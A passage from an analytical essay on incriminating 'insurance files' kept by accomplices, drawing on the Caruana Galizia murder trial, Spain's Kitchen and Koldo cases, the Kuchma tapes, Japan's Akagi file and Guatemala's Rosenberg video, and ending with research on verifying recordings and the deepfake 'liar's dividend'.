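Fenech's trial began on 1 July 2026. By then the courts had convicted five other men over the murder. Vince Muscat received 15 years, the Degiorgio brothers received 40 years each, and the two men who supplied the bomb received life sentences. None of these convictions established who had commissioned the killing.

More than ten hours of Theuma's recordings of Fenech were central to the prosecution's case, according to *Ex-Chief of Staff for Malta's Former Prime Minister Testifies Against Childhood Friend* (Bonnici, 2026). The recordings were hard to use as evidence. An expert had extracted 198 gigabytes of data from the devices in the box, but some recordings ran for two hours with nothing audible, and the speech in others was so unclear that a magistrate had to appoint someone to transcribe it.

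The meaning of the recordings was often in dispute even when the words were clear. On one tape, Fenech says twice that Schembri had "gone into the fire" for him. Schembri told the court that he had helped Fenech as a friend and denied leaking information from the murder investigation. He also testified that Fenech had once said things that made him think Fenech might have been behind the murder.

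The defence used the tapes against Theuma, because they had also recorded his side of the conversations, including claims that he had paid Cutajar €15,000 and €16,000. Theuma now told the court that Cutajar had never taken money from him and that everything he had said about the commissioner on the recordings was a bluff, which meant he had lied either on tape or to the jury. The defence pointed out that some of the information he claimed to have invented matched what was circulating about the police investigation.

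Theuma had also written a letter in 2018 that implicated Schembri in the murder, as protection in case somebody killed him. Under cross-examination, Theuma admitted that Schembri had never spoken to him about Caruana Galizia, ordered the killing or paid him. "Yes, I lied," he said, but added that he had been convinced at the time that Schembri and Fenech were working together.

The letter shows how making a file a better deterrent can make it worse evidence. A frightened man may want to name everyone who might harm him, and a letter that accuses the prime minister's chief of staff is more alarming than one that accuses only a businessman. But a false accusation gives a defence lawyer an easy way to attack the true ones. If Theuma had died, nobody could have asked him which parts of the letter were true.

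He did not retract his main accusation. "There's only one truth," he told Fenech's lawyer, and repeated that Fenech had given him €150,000 to have Caruana Galizia killed.

Fenech testified for four days and gave a different account. He said that in late 2016 Theuma told him of a plan to kill Caruana Galizia and claimed to have already paid €30,000 on Fenech's word. Fenech said he had given no such word and had handed over €50,000 to cover Theuma's expenses and have the plan stopped. He used his passport to argue that he was on a cruise when Theuma claimed they had met at the restaurant. He admitted passing on information, which he said came from Schembri, about the coming arrests, and called this "the biggest mistake of my life".

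According to The Shift News, Fenech said he later paid Theuma about €400,000. He blamed his situation on a cocaine addiction, on alleged blackmail by Theuma and on having stayed loyal to Schembri. He accused Schembri of ordering the murder. Prosecutors rejected Fenech's account and pointed to inconsistencies in it. Schembri denies the accusation and faces no charge over the killing. Two of the three convicted hitmen have also accused him, but their accounts are open to doubt too. OCCRP's *Hitmen Name Former Minister and Chief of Staff* reports that one of the hitmen, George Degiorgio, admitted in court that he had deliberately withheld the full story from investigators.

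After 55 days and more than 100 witnesses, the jury found Fenech not guilty by eight votes to one on both charges. Jurors in Malta don't give reasons for their verdicts, and The Malta Independent's *How Yorgen Fenech’s acquittal could shape Malta in the months to come* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can know exactly why they acquitted him. The acquittal doesn't establish that the tapes were misleading, that Theuma was an extortionist or that Schembri had any part in the murder. The judge sent the trial evidence to the chief of police, who will decide whether to bring proceedings against anyone else.

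The attorney general appealed on 22 September. The Malta Independent's *Prosecution appeals Yorgen Fenech acquittal in Daphne Caruana Galizia murder case* (2026) explains that the grounds for challenging a jury's verdict are narrow. The prosecution has to show a grave irregularity in the proceedings or a clear legal error that could have affected the outcome. If it succeeds, the judges can order a retrial before a new jury.

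Police also arrested three jurors, a reserve juror and one juror's husband over alleged social media posts, and were investigating whether a juror had access to a phone during the trial. They released all five on bail and had brought no charges when the prosecution appealed. Illum's *Il-Qorti tagħti għaxart ijiem oħra lid-difiża ta’ Yorgen Fenech* reports that this inquiry is separate from the appeal. On 18 November the appeal court was still dealing with preliminary matters. Illum's *Yorgen Fenech jitlob li l-Prim Imħallef ma jismax l-appell tal-Avukat Ġenerali* reports that Fenech had asked the chief justice to step aside because the chief justice had taken part in an earlier judgment that called Arnaud's testimony credible.

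### Whether the tapes kept Theuma alive

Theuma survived the 13 months between the day he says Fenech learned of the tapes and his own arrest. The tapes may have protected him, but there are several other possible explanations.

The simplest explanation is that Fenech never meant Theuma any harm, as Fenech's own account implies. In that case, the tapes had no threat from him to deter. Lovin Malta reported an allegation that Fenech had tried to buy cyanide on the dark web, and linked it to fears that Theuma might have been murdered. The allegation does not establish that anyone planned to poison Theuma.

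On the prosecution's account, a principal would still have had other reasons to leave Theuma alone. Theuma was the link to the Degiorgio brothers, and Arnaud testified that Theuma estimated he had passed them about half a million euros for legal expenses and to reassure them. If Theuma had died and the money had stopped, the brothers might have talked. The police were also watching him closely.

The file was poorly designed to deter anyone from killing Theuma. It had no automatic release, and he carried the evidence around in a box, so anyone who killed him and took it would have removed much of the danger. He had also given some of the material to Fenech, the man it was supposed to restrain. Fenech's lawyers later appeared to have a recording that was missing from the prosecution's files, according to Lovin Malta's *Yorgen Fenech Has A Damning Copy Of Melvin Theuma Recording*.

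Police surveillance may have made up for some of this. If Theuma had died suddenly after June 2018, detectives who knew about his recordings would have had good reason to search for them. A principal with good sources inside the investigation could have worked this out. The police might then have served as a kind of trigger, though one Theuma had not arranged and could not rely on.

### Insurance or extortion

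Both men agree that Fenech gave Theuma a lot of money after the murder, but they disagree about why. Fenech's lawyer suggested that Theuma had used the recordings, the photograph and the job documents to blackmail Fenech, which Theuma denied. Fenech's own evidence was unclear. He described threats and frequent requests for money, but also told the court, "I used to use the word 'blackmail,' but I was wrong."

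Other testimony can be read either way. Brincat said that Theuma had wanted to ask Schembri for money. The money that Theuma passed to the Degiorgio brothers could have come from a principal paying his hitmen to keep quiet, as the prosecution argued, or from a rich man whom Theuma, his driver, had frightened into paying, as the defence argued. A tape of Theuma asking for bail money doesn't settle the question, because he might say much the same thing in both cases.

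The money could have mattered in two ways. While Theuma was free, each request raised the cost of leaving him alive, as in the earlier inequality. At the trial, the payments helped the defence present the file as a tool of extortion. An accomplice who asks for money while holding tapes may therefore make it harder to get a court to believe them later.

### What the tapes were worth to prosecutors

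The recordings probably helped Theuma most when he handed them over. Vince Muscat offered to talk in 2018, but the authorities initially rejected the request for a pardon, and he was eventually sentenced to 15 years for the murder. Theuma admitted organising the same crime but had a signed agreement five days after his arrest. Part of the difference was that Theuma could name the man he said had commissioned the murder and describe their meetings at first hand, while much of Vince Muscat's information was second-hand. But prosecutors could also check Theuma's story against the recordings, and he had expected them to help him in this way.

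The recordings also largely protected the middleman from taking the blame alone, as he had feared, since he went free after naming Fenech. That protection did not depend on a conviction, because the authorities had to decide in November 2019 whether his evidence was worth a pardon, almost seven years before a jury decided whether it proved Fenech's guilt.

The file seriously harmed Fenech even without a conviction. The tapes contributed to his arrest, and he then spent more than five years in detention. If a principal foresees losses like these, a file may deter him even when he expects an acquittal. But most of Fenech's losses followed from his accomplice's decision to inform, which is also the main reason a principal might want an accomplice dead.

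## Political insiders who kept records on their superiors

Melvin Theuma feared for his life, but officials and party workers who keep records on a superior more often fear prison, disgrace or being blamed for his orders. A superior in government may also be able to send the police to find a file, while a businessman would have to hire a burglar. Several of these files have become public in Spain, Ukraine and Japan, but seldom in the way their owners would have chosen.

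### The search for the treasurer's papers

Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of Spain's conservative People's Party, kept handwritten accounts of secret cash payments. The press published copies in January 2013. That June, a judge investigating the party's finances in the Gürtel case sent him to prison to await trial, and in July he confirmed in court that the accounts were his. Prosecutors say he had also hinted at audio recordings that compromised Mariano Rajoy, then the prime minister, and Javier Arenas, a senior figure in the party, according to Ara's *The Prosecutor's Office points out Fernández Díaz as the leader* (2026).

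That summer police officers watched the people around Bárcenas and recruited his driver, Sergio Ríos, as an informant. They called Ríos "the cook", and the operation became known as Kitchen. *Los acusados de 'Kitchen' mantienen hasta el final un relato defensivo* (Sánchez Castrillo, 2026) points out that the defendants have never denied the surveillance, which more than twenty police reports document. They dispute its purpose. Prosecutors say the interior ministry directed a criminal operation to take documents that could hurt the party and to obstruct the Gürtel investigation. The defendants, who include the former interior minister Jorge Fernández Díaz, say the police were lawfully looking for money that Bárcenas had hidden abroad. The prosecutor replied that another police unit already had the Swiss accounts under control.

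The trial ended on 28 July 2026 after four months and about a hundred witnesses. Prosecutors asked for 15 years in prison for Fernández Díaz and twelve and a half for the driver. The court had not given its judgment by 24 November, when the journalist Ekaizer (2026), in *El desmesurado sentido común de una jueza*, expected it before the end of the year. The operation's alleged purpose has therefore not been proven in court. If the defence is right, Kitchen was a search for money and has little to do with insurance files.

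If the prosecutors are right, the case fits the earlier argument that a holder who reveals his recordings invites a search for them. A government can search at little extra expense because it already employs the searchers. Bárcenas was in prison and could not move anything himself. His driver still had access to the family, so hiding places that a stranger would not have found offered little protection against the driver.

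The searchers may nevertheless have come too late. In an October 2013 message that prosecutors attribute to the minister, the sender relays the driver's report that Bárcenas had already given his lawyers the material from some copied devices. Copying a file doesn't lower the chance of release if the owner has another copy, but it does let the superior learn what the holder has. If the rumoured recordings turn out to be missing or harmless, the superior no longer needs to fear them.

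The party might have been unable to give Bárcenas what he needed most, an end to the corruption case. A man who has hired killers can decide not to send them, but a prime minister in a country with independent judges can't simply end such a case, however much he fears the defendant. In May 2018 the National Court convicted Bárcenas in the Gürtel case and found that the party had benefited from the scheme. Rajoy lost a vote of no confidence a week later. By then the secrets had damaged both sides, and Bárcenas went back to prison. At the Kitchen trial Rajoy denied everything and called it "absolutely false" that he had destroyed a page of Bárcenas's papers, according to Ara's *Seen for sentence the trial of the Kitchen case* (2026).

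### The people who ran the search kept files too

Everyone who helps steal a compromising file learns another secret about the person who ordered the theft. Two of the defendants had kept records of their own.

Francisco Martínez, Fernández Díaz's deputy at the interior ministry, kept text messages that he attributed to the minister and had a notary certify them. In one from July 2013, the sender names Ríos as the driver. In one from August, the sender insists that "this information must be obtained", and in another, from October, he reports that the operation had succeeded. A notary can't confirm who typed a message, but his record shows that the text was on the phone on a certain date. In Spain the notary also keeps the original of that record, which makes it hard to steal. This gives an official strong protection if he fears that his superior will one day claim to have known nothing.

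Ara describes the messages as the direct cause of the minister's indictment, because the other main evidence, a police commissioner's diaries, did not mention him by name. Fernández Díaz denies that the messages exist and says he first heard of the operation from the press. Pascual (2026) reports in *El exministro Fernández Díaz alega que se le quiere condenar en 'Kitchen'* that his lawyer argued in his closing speech that the accusers wanted to convict Fernández Díaz for the office he had held.

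The messages have not visibly helped Martínez. Prosecutors are seeking the same 15-year sentence for him as for the minister. The two men were openly hostile during the investigation, but neither Martínez nor his lawyer mentioned the messages at the trial. Martínez joined the others in calling the operation lawful.

His change of approach makes sense. The messages can't show that his superior knew about the operation without showing that Martínez knew too. If all the defendants maintain that it was legal, they may all go free. Suppose Martínez thought that this joint defence had a 40% chance of success and that he would get 15 years if it failed. His expected sentence would be nine years, so accusing the minister would help him only if prosecutors offered him less than that. Even if he stays silent about the messages, he can't withdraw them, and they are now a central part of the prosecutors'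 case.

The diaries belonged to José Manuel Villarejo, a police commissioner who had secretly recorded politicians, business people and colleagues for years. Police arrested him in November 2017 in another case and seized a vast archive. If he had expected the archive to protect him, it did not keep him out of prison, where he spent more than three years awaiting trial. In the Kitchen case, prosecutors want 19 years for him, the longest sentence they have requested.

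Villarejo's notes became evidence because he had apparently written them for himself. The prosecutor argued that he "did not deceive himself" in his notebooks, which mention a need to pass on news from "the cook" and to tell "number 1". The prosecution takes "number 1" to mean Fernández Díaz. Theuma, by contrast, wrote his 2018 letter for other people to read if he died, and he later admitted that part of it was false. Someone writing privately has less reason to exaggerate or to leave out his own crimes, but he also has less reason to explain abbreviations, so both sides can argue over what the notes mean. Villarejo's lawyer called the diaries "subjective impressions", according to RTVE's *Juicio Kitchen en directo* (2026), and Villarejo told the court that he could no longer explain some of the entries.

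Brussels Signal (2026) reports that he also partly retracted earlier statements and called the core operation "official and correct", while claiming that Rajoy had taken advantage of it through intermediaries. In his last words to the court, he apologised to the people he had recorded.

One part of the archive may still hurt a former superior. Near the end of the trial, another judge asked police to examine recordings of Villarejo and María Dolores de Cospedal, formerly the party's second-in-command, for signs of a crime. In one, she appears to say that the president, meaning Rajoy, had told her about the matter. Cospedal denies giving Villarejo any commission. A large archive can lead to new cases long after its owner has lost control of it and can no longer benefit from it.

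### Recordings that the police found first

Koldo García started as a driver for José Luis Ábalos, the organisation secretary of Spain's Socialist Party, on the recommendation of another party official, Santos Cerdán. When Ábalos became a minister in 2018, he made García his adviser. Officials came to treat what García said as coming from the minister, and García handled the minister's cash, according to *Sentencia núm. 418/2026* (2026), the Supreme Court judgment that convicted García and Ábalos.

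The police searched García's home in February 2024 and seized his electronic devices, which held recordings of him talking with Ábalos and Cerdán. The Civil Guard, the police force in charge of the investigation, analysed the recordings in a report dated 5 June 2025, which became public a week later. Investigators believed the three men were discussing illegal commissions on public works. Cerdán, by then one of the most powerful people in the party, resigned the day the report became public and later spent nearly five months in pre-trial detention. He denies wrongdoing.

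Nobody has established why García recorded these conversations. He might have wanted protection. But investigators understood the discussions to be partly about money still owed, and a man who collects payments for someone else has an ordinary reason to keep track of who promised what. The cartel managers who kept incriminating memos did so partly because they needed notes. García may also have recorded some conversations without any plan, in which case it would be wrong to call those recordings his insurance policy.

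Whatever García's reason for keeping the recordings, they were unsafe with him because he was one of the people the police were most likely to search. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model of criminal groups implies that such people should not hold evidence. There is no sign that he had warned Ábalos or Cerdán about the recordings, and without a warning the recordings couldn't have deterred either man. They also incriminated García, because he took part in the conversations.

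On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously found that Ábalos, García and the businessman Víctor de Aldama had formed a criminal organisation. They had used Ábalos's position as minister to steer contracts, including two for face masks during the pandemic, to a company linked to Aldama. Williamson's *Ábalos sentenced to 24 years in Spain’s first Koldo case ruling* reports that the court sentenced Ábalos to 24 years and three months and García to 19 years and eight months. Ábalos will serve at most 16 and a half years and García at most 15, according to ebredigital.cat. The judgment is final, according to Ara's *The Supreme lifts the precautionary measures against Aldama* (2026).

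The recordings contributed to these convictions but were not the main evidence for them. In September 2025 the investigating judge had moved the public-works allegations, the main subject of the recordings, into a separate case with nine suspects, including García. Cerdán's part of that case had moved to the National Court by February 2026, according to a deputy who questioned him at an inquiry recorded by the Parlamento de Navarra (2026). The Supreme Court kept a copy of the June 2025 police report and cites it, along with an earlier one, as corroboration that the three men worked together. For the payments and the mask contracts, the court relies on Aldama's testimony and on messages, emails, bank records and contracts.

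The defendants had questioned how the police obtained and stored the digital evidence. The court found no break in the chain of custody and held that the Civil Guard officers' detailed testimony established that the data were intact and traceable. Identifying the voices is a separate question from how the data were handled, and it matters more for the public-works case, where the recordings are central.

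### The businessman who traded his papers

Aldama received a much lighter punishment than García, although the court found that he had paid the bribes. It suspended his sentence of four and a half years and, El País (2026) reports, spared him a fine of €3.7 million. In return, he must not reoffend, must report on his activities every six months and must do a year of community work.

Aldama began to cooperate only after the investigation had started and a judge had placed restrictions on him. A Spanish court can't convict someone on a co-defendant's word alone, because a defendant has no duty to tell the truth. Other evidence has to connect that person to the crime. Aldama supplied records of trips, payments and property contracts, and the investigators could check his story against them. For example, he said he had paid €10,000 a month to García, and later to García's brother, from October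 2019 to June 2022. Investigators had seized a spreadsheet of Aldama's that listed €11,500 beside the nickname "grandullón", or "big guy", which they identified as García. A note on another man's phone read "K.10.000".

One of the contracts resembles the "hostages" in the economic models. In April 2019 Aldama signed a lease that gave Ábalos the option to buy a flat in central Madrid for €750,000, though an expert valued it at about €1.44 million. Ábalos never lived there or paid rent, and the court concluded that the lease was really security for the commissions Aldama had promised him. If Aldama failed to pay, Ábalos could buy the flat for almost €700,000 less than its estimated value. The lease was therefore designed to compensate the cheated partner, as the most effective pledges did in the hostage experiments that Raub reviewed. It protected Ábalos while the partnership lasted, but helped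 to convict him once Aldama needed a deal with prosecutors.

García and Aldama differed in other ways that affected their sentences, and García was convicted of more offences as a public official. But the comparison suggests that an accomplice gets more leniency for evidence he brings to the authorities than for evidence they find in his home. Once the authorities had found García's recordings, he could still have explained them to the court, but he could no longer offer to reveal that they existed.

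### A bodyguard who released his tapes while alive

Mykola Melnychenko, an officer in the security detail of Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, disclosed recordings that he said he had made secretly in the president's office. He left Ukraine in November 2000, before they became public. On 28 November the opposition politician Oleksandr Moroz told parliament that the recordings implicated Kuchma in the disappearance of Georgiy Gongadze, a journalist whose headless body had been found in a forest earlier that month. Kuchma denied any part in the murder and said the recordings had been doctored. The United States granted Melnychenko asylum in 2001.

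Melnychenko's tapes can't have deterred Kuchma before November 2000, because Kuchma apparently didn't know about them. Melnychenko instead relied on distance for protection, and later on a foreign government. He has said that he acted to expose crimes, while others have suspected that a political rival or an intelligence service was behind him. Whether he had such backing has never been settled, but it matters because a man with powerful backers needs an insurance file less than an accomplice acting alone.

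Publishing the recordings removes the most obvious reason to kill the person who holds them, since his death can no longer keep the published part secret. But someone they incriminate could still gain from silencing him, because he has to explain how he made the recordings if they are to count as evidence, and he may have others that he hasn't released. Other people who appear in the recordings may also be in danger. Yuriy Kravchenko, a former interior minister whose alleged conversations with Kuchma were among the most damaging, died of gunshot wounds in March 2005, on the day prosecutors were due to question him. The authorities ruled his death a suicide.

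The tapes set off months of protests and badly damaged Kuchma's reputation abroad, but he served out his term, which ended in January 2005. Courts eventually convicted four former police officers of killing Gongadze. Prosecutors did not charge Kuchma until March 2011. That October the Constitutional Court ruled that illegally obtained evidence could not support a criminal accusation, and in December a Kyiv court threw out the case. A secret recording can therefore do political damage without leading to a conviction, because the law may not allow a court to use it. If an accomplice relies on the fear of prison to restrain his principal, both would need to know their country's rules on secret recordings.

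### A record that outlived its author

Toshio Akagi worked in Osaka for a regional office of Japan's finance ministry. In 2016 the office sold public land to a school operator, Moritomo Gakuen, at a discount of about 800 million yen. The sale became a scandal because the wife of the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, had agreed to be honorary principal of the planned school. In February 2017 Abe told parliament that he would resign if he or his wife had been involved in the sale. Later that month Akagi's superiors told him to help remove passages from the official records, including references to Abe's wife. He objected but did as they asked, and he documented what had happened. He took his own life in March 2018, days after a newspaper revealed the alterations, and the ministry then admitted them.

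Like Theuma, Akagi wanted a defence against blame, and his file included the names of the people who had given the orders. He had no reason to fear murder, and he never threatened anyone. In a separate note he wrote that the instructions had come from Nobuhisa Sagawa, who then headed the bureau in charge of state property. His widow, Masako Akagi, published the note in March 2020 and sued Sagawa and the state.

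She had the note because he had left it at home. The file was harder to get because it was at his office, held by the organisation it incriminated. She knew of it only because one of his former supervisors had told her. For more than a year the government declined to confirm that the file existed. In June 2021 it handed over 518 pages, partly blacked out, including emails with instructions from the ministry in Tokyo. That December the state accepted her claim in full and agreed to pay about 107 million yen. She had wanted officials to testify about the orders more than she wanted the money, but accepting the claim ended that part of the lawsuit, so none had to.

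Her case against Sagawa failed because the courts held that officials are not personally liable for damage they do in the course of their duties. The Supreme Court rejected her last appeal in March 2025. Prosecutors had decided in 2018 not to charge anyone over the alterations. But in January 2025 she won a ruling from the Osaka High Court that overturned the ministry's refusal to say whether it held the documents it had given to prosecutors. The government didn't appeal, and in April 2025 the ministry began to release the documents in batches, from a collection of more than 170,000 pages. Some of the numbered records were missing, and the ministry said that officials had probably discarded them.

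Akagi's file came out a little over three years after his death because one colleague talked and his widow sued. He had not arranged for either to happen. If he had kept a second copy at home, she would have avoided more than a year in court, but he might have lost his job or faced a charge for taking official papers home. An accomplice to a private crime has fewer rules to worry about and can give copies to anyone he likes.

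### The cases side by side

The table includes Theuma for comparison. The Kitchen entries describe the prosecution's case, on which the court has yet to rule.

| Holder | Where the file was | Did the superior know? | What brought it out | Result for the holder | Result for the superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bárcenas | With him, his family and his lawyers | Yes, in part | Press reports, then his own testimony | Prison; alleged theft of material | Rajoy lost office in 2018 |
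| Martínez | On his phone and with a notary | Not clear | The criminal investigation | On trial; 15 years sought | On trial; 15 years sought |
| Villarejo | In his own archive | Not clear | His arrest | Prison; 19 years sought | New inquiry into some recordings |
| García | On devices at home | Apparently not | A police search | 19 years and 8 months | Ábalos: 24 years and 3 months |
| Melnychenko | With him, then abroad | Apparently not | His own decision | Asylum | Kuchma finished his term; case dropped |
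| Akagi | At his office | His office did | His widow's lawsuit | Died before release | State paid; no prosecutions |
| Theuma | In a box he carried | Yes | His arrest and pardon deal | Pardon | Fenech detained, then acquitted; appeal pending |

None of the seven files came out because a dead man's switch worked. Investigators obtained several of them while the holder was alive, and it took a lawsuit to obtain Akagi's. Theuma is the only owner known to have told the man he feared about his file in the hope of staying alive. The political cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how files leak but very little about whether they deter murder.

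### What case reports cannot show

Courts mostly see insurance files that the police seized or the holders traded. A file that works rarely comes to light, because the superior leaves the holder alone and the holder keeps it hidden until both are dead. A file may also stay unknown when it fails completely, because the superior's men kill the holder and burn the tapes, and the police treat the case as an ordinary murder or disappearance.

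An invented example shows how much uneven disclosure could distort the record. Suppose 1,000 accomplices keep files. Of these, 700 stay unharmed and never release anything, and the public learns of 5% of them, or 35. Another 200 lose their files to the police or trade them, and 90% of these cases, or 180, become known. The last 100 are murdered and their files disappear, and only 10 of these cases come to light. The public then knows of 225 cases. The holder stayed safe and kept his secret in only 16% of them, compared with 70% of all cases, and was murdered in 4%, compared with 10%. Someone who counted the known cases couldn't correct these figures without knowing how many cases of each kind stay hidden.

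Some of the 700 holders were never in danger, because their principals trusted them or were unwilling to kill, so even a complete list would include files that seemed to work but had no effect. Comparing holders with accomplices who kept no file would not fully solve this, because those who keep files are probably the ones with most to fear. If holders died more often, that might only mean that they had judged their danger correctly.

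The terms people use for these files also mislead. Once a recording surfaces, its owner has good reason to call it protection rather than blackmail, and the person he recorded has good reason to call it blackmail or a forgery. Journalists like the phrase "insurance policy" too. Few owners wrote down at the time what they meant to do with their recordings, and García's purpose, for example, is still unknown.

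The known cases also come mainly from countries where a judge can order a search of a minister's aide and a newspaper can report the findings. Where the police answer to the superior, more files probably disappear before outsiders hear of them. Insiders there probably also have less reason to keep a file, since it protects them less when nobody who saw it would punish anyone.

Case reports are more reliable for showing what can go wrong than how often it does. If a court accepts the prosecution's account of Kitchen, that one case will be enough to establish that a family driver can be a weak point. Estimating how often drivers betray their employers would require a different kind of evidence. Interviews with convicted accomplices could provide some of it, if researchers asked whether they had kept evidence, whether they had told their principals and what happened next. Such interviews would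 still miss accomplices whose principals killed them and those the police never caught.

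## How recordings and accusations are tested for truth

A principal who can explain a recording away has little reason to fear its release. In the earlier example, the chance that people would believe the file was one of the three 80% chances that made up the release probability. If the other two stay at 80%, and people would still believe a living holder, the file in the base case stops protecting the holder once the chance that people would believe it after his death falls to about 31%.

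### What courts and newsrooms ask about a recording

Courts and newsrooms want to know whether a recording is authentic and complete, why someone made it, who is speaking and what they meant.

To check authenticity, an examiner prefers the original device to a copy, because the device often stores details that copying can destroy. A log of everyone who has handled the device shows who had a chance to tamper with it. A recorder near mains wiring may also pick up a faint hum, whose frequency drifts in the same way across the whole power grid. A sudden jump in the hum suggests an edit, and matching the hum to records of the grid's frequency can date the recording.

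An unedited recording may still be incomplete, because the holder chose when to start and stop recording. If he taped twenty conversations and released the two that sound worst, an examiner could find nothing wrong with either file.

Experts who compare voices often report how much more likely the similarities are if the suspect is speaking than if someone else is. If that figure is 1,000 and any of 10,000 men could have been the speaker, the chance that it was the suspect is only about 9%. If other evidence narrows the field to ten men, the chance rises to about 99%. Because the test compares the suspect with other people, it doesn't rule out a clone made from recordings of his voice. Whether the recording was tampered with is also a separate question, as it was with Koldo García's recordings.

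The meaning of a recording can stay in doubt even when the words are clear, as it did for several passages on the tapes in Yorgen Fenech's trial, which ended in his acquittal. The accomplice's motive for recording may explain how the conversation went. An accomplice who wants evidence asks leading questions, and a frightened or impatient listener may not correct a false statement.

A newspaper can publish a recording that would never secure a conviction. But it can't order a phone company to hand over records, and it risks a libel suit if its story is wrong. A doubtful tape is therefore probably a better threat against a politician, who fears bad press, than against a businessman who mainly fears prison.

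### Why an accomplice's word needs support

Because an accomplice took part in the crime, he can describe it accurately and change only the name of the person who gave the orders. A pardon for naming someone important gives him a strong reason to do so. Investigators can confirm his account of the weapon, the date and the getaway car without establishing that he named the right person.

A California court can't convict on an accomplice's testimony unless other evidence tends to connect the defendant with the crime. Evidence that only shows the crime took place is not enough. Spain has a similar rule, which a Spanish court applied to Víctor de Aldama's testimony, and a second co-defendant's word does not count as support under it. Maltese law is less strict. If an accomplice is the only witness against the accused, the judge must direct the jury to treat his evidence with caution, but the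 jury can still convict. English judges had to give a similar warning until Parliament made it optional in 1994. US federal courts also let juries convict on an accomplice's word alone.

A recording can supply the missing support for the holder's account, because the principal's own voice may connect him with the crime. The holder's letters and diaries are much weaker evidence, since they only repeat his word. Even a recording depends partly on his word if nobody else knows when and how he made it, so it helps if he hands the device to a lawyer or notary soon after each conversation.

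The holder's death makes his written accusations harder to use, because defendants in the United States have a right to confront the witnesses against them. A court will generally admit a murdered witness's formal accusation only if the defendant killed him to stop him testifying. In 1998 Julie Jensen of Wisconsin gave a neighbour a letter for the police in case anything happened to her. In it she named her husband, Mark, as her first suspect. She died of poisoning about two weeks later. A jury convicted him in 2008 after hearing the letter, but courts later ruled that the trial judge should not have admitted it. A second jury convicted him in 2023 without it. A tape of the principal speaking largely avoids this problem, because a court can use his own words against him.

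### Rodrigo Rosenberg's video

Gunmen killed Rodrigo Rosenberg, a prominent Guatemalan lawyer, on 10 May 2009. In a video released the next day, he said that if people were watching it, President Álvaro Colom had murdered him. The video was a genuine recording of Rosenberg, and his meaning was plain. He also claimed to have all the evidence, and his death seemed to confirm his accusation.

The UN-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) investigated Rosenberg's murder for eight months. Global Voices (2010) reports that the team had 300 investigators from 11 countries. In January 2010, CICIG's head, the Spanish jurist Carlos Castresana, announced that Rosenberg had arranged the murder himself.

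Mobile phone records were important evidence. Investigators concluded from the pattern of calls that Rosenberg had asked the businessmen Francisco and José Valdés to organise a contract killing, according to The Tico Times' *Probe* (2010). Some accounts describe the two men as his cousins, others as his former wife's cousins. Rosenberg told them he needed a hitman to deal with an extortionist. Castresana explains in AS/COA's *Murder Accusations against Guatemalan President* that the killers did not know their target had ordered the murder.

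Rosenberg had also faked evidence for his story. ABA Journal's *Guatemalan Lawyer Hired Hitmen to Kill Himself, Accused Prez* reports that he bought two phones, one to talk to his killers and the other to make threatening calls to his own number. He had told colleagues he was leaving the law firm. CICIG found no sign that the president was involved and no trace of the evidence Rosenberg claimed to have.

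Rosenberg may well have believed that Colom was a murderer. He blamed the government for the killing of his girlfriend and her father. His mother had also died recently, and he was going through a divorce. Fox News reports that a Guatemalan lawyer later accused Castresana's successor of concealing information about the case, but anyone who rejects CICIG's conclusion still has to explain the calls.

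Even after a murder, the victim's own prediction is weak evidence of who wanted him dead. If the holder of an insurance file dies violently, investigators also have to consider as suspects the rivals of the person he worked for and, in rare cases, the holder himself. In Rosenberg's case, the call records were valuable because they came from phone companies with no stake in the story and he could not edit them.

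### Calling a genuine recording fake

A principal can also claim that a genuine recording is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". As people learn how convincing deepfakes (realistic fabrications made with AI) can be, a guilty person's denial becomes easier to believe.

In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants watched a short video or read a transcript of a real incident in which one of four former politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

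When the evidence was text, the two versions of the claim that it was fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who called the evidence fake. When the evidence was video, support rose significantly in only one of four comparisons, by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents.

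The effect on belief was less consistent. In the last experiment, 44% of readers who saw no denial thought the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a false claim that it was misinformation. Earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, mostly found no effect. If a false claim of forgery reduced belief in an insurance file by the same proportion as in the last experiment, it would lower the release probability from 0.5 to about 0.4. That would still be enough to deter the principal in the base case.

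It is also unclear whether fear of fakes has given liars a defense they didn't already have. One experiment compared three ways a politician could respond to a written report. Claiming the report was fake earned more support than apologizing, but not significantly more than simply denying it. In another experiment, claiming fakery earned the politician slightly more support, but a fact-check that contradicted the politician eliminated the gain. An independent expert who is ready to confirm an accomplice's file could similarly help protect it against claims that it is fake.

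None of these experiments tested audio alone, which is the usual form of an insurance file. Schiff and colleagues mention a real case in which the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed offensive recordings of himself as "phony, engineered tapes" despite expert confirmation. It is still unknown whether audio is as hard to discredit with such claims as video was.

Video may also be losing its advantage. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.39 or 4.07 out of 7, depending on the politician, compared with about 3 after an apology. They were also more inclined to think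 the video had been manipulated.

Some of that gap probably reflects the damage to a politician from apologising for being drunk at work, since nobody in the experiment saw a politician stay silent. Only about a sixth of the effect was explained by the belief that the video was fake. The experiment also took place in early 2024, so it can't show how people react now that they have seen many more convincing fakes.

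People are poor at telling real from fake unaided, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The study asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 items as authentic or AI-generated. They did no better than chance on audio and images, and worse than chance on video and text. They were too ready to accept fake audio and to dismiss genuine text, and legal training did not help. People may therefore believe an accomplice's tape, whether real or forged, more readily than his chat log.

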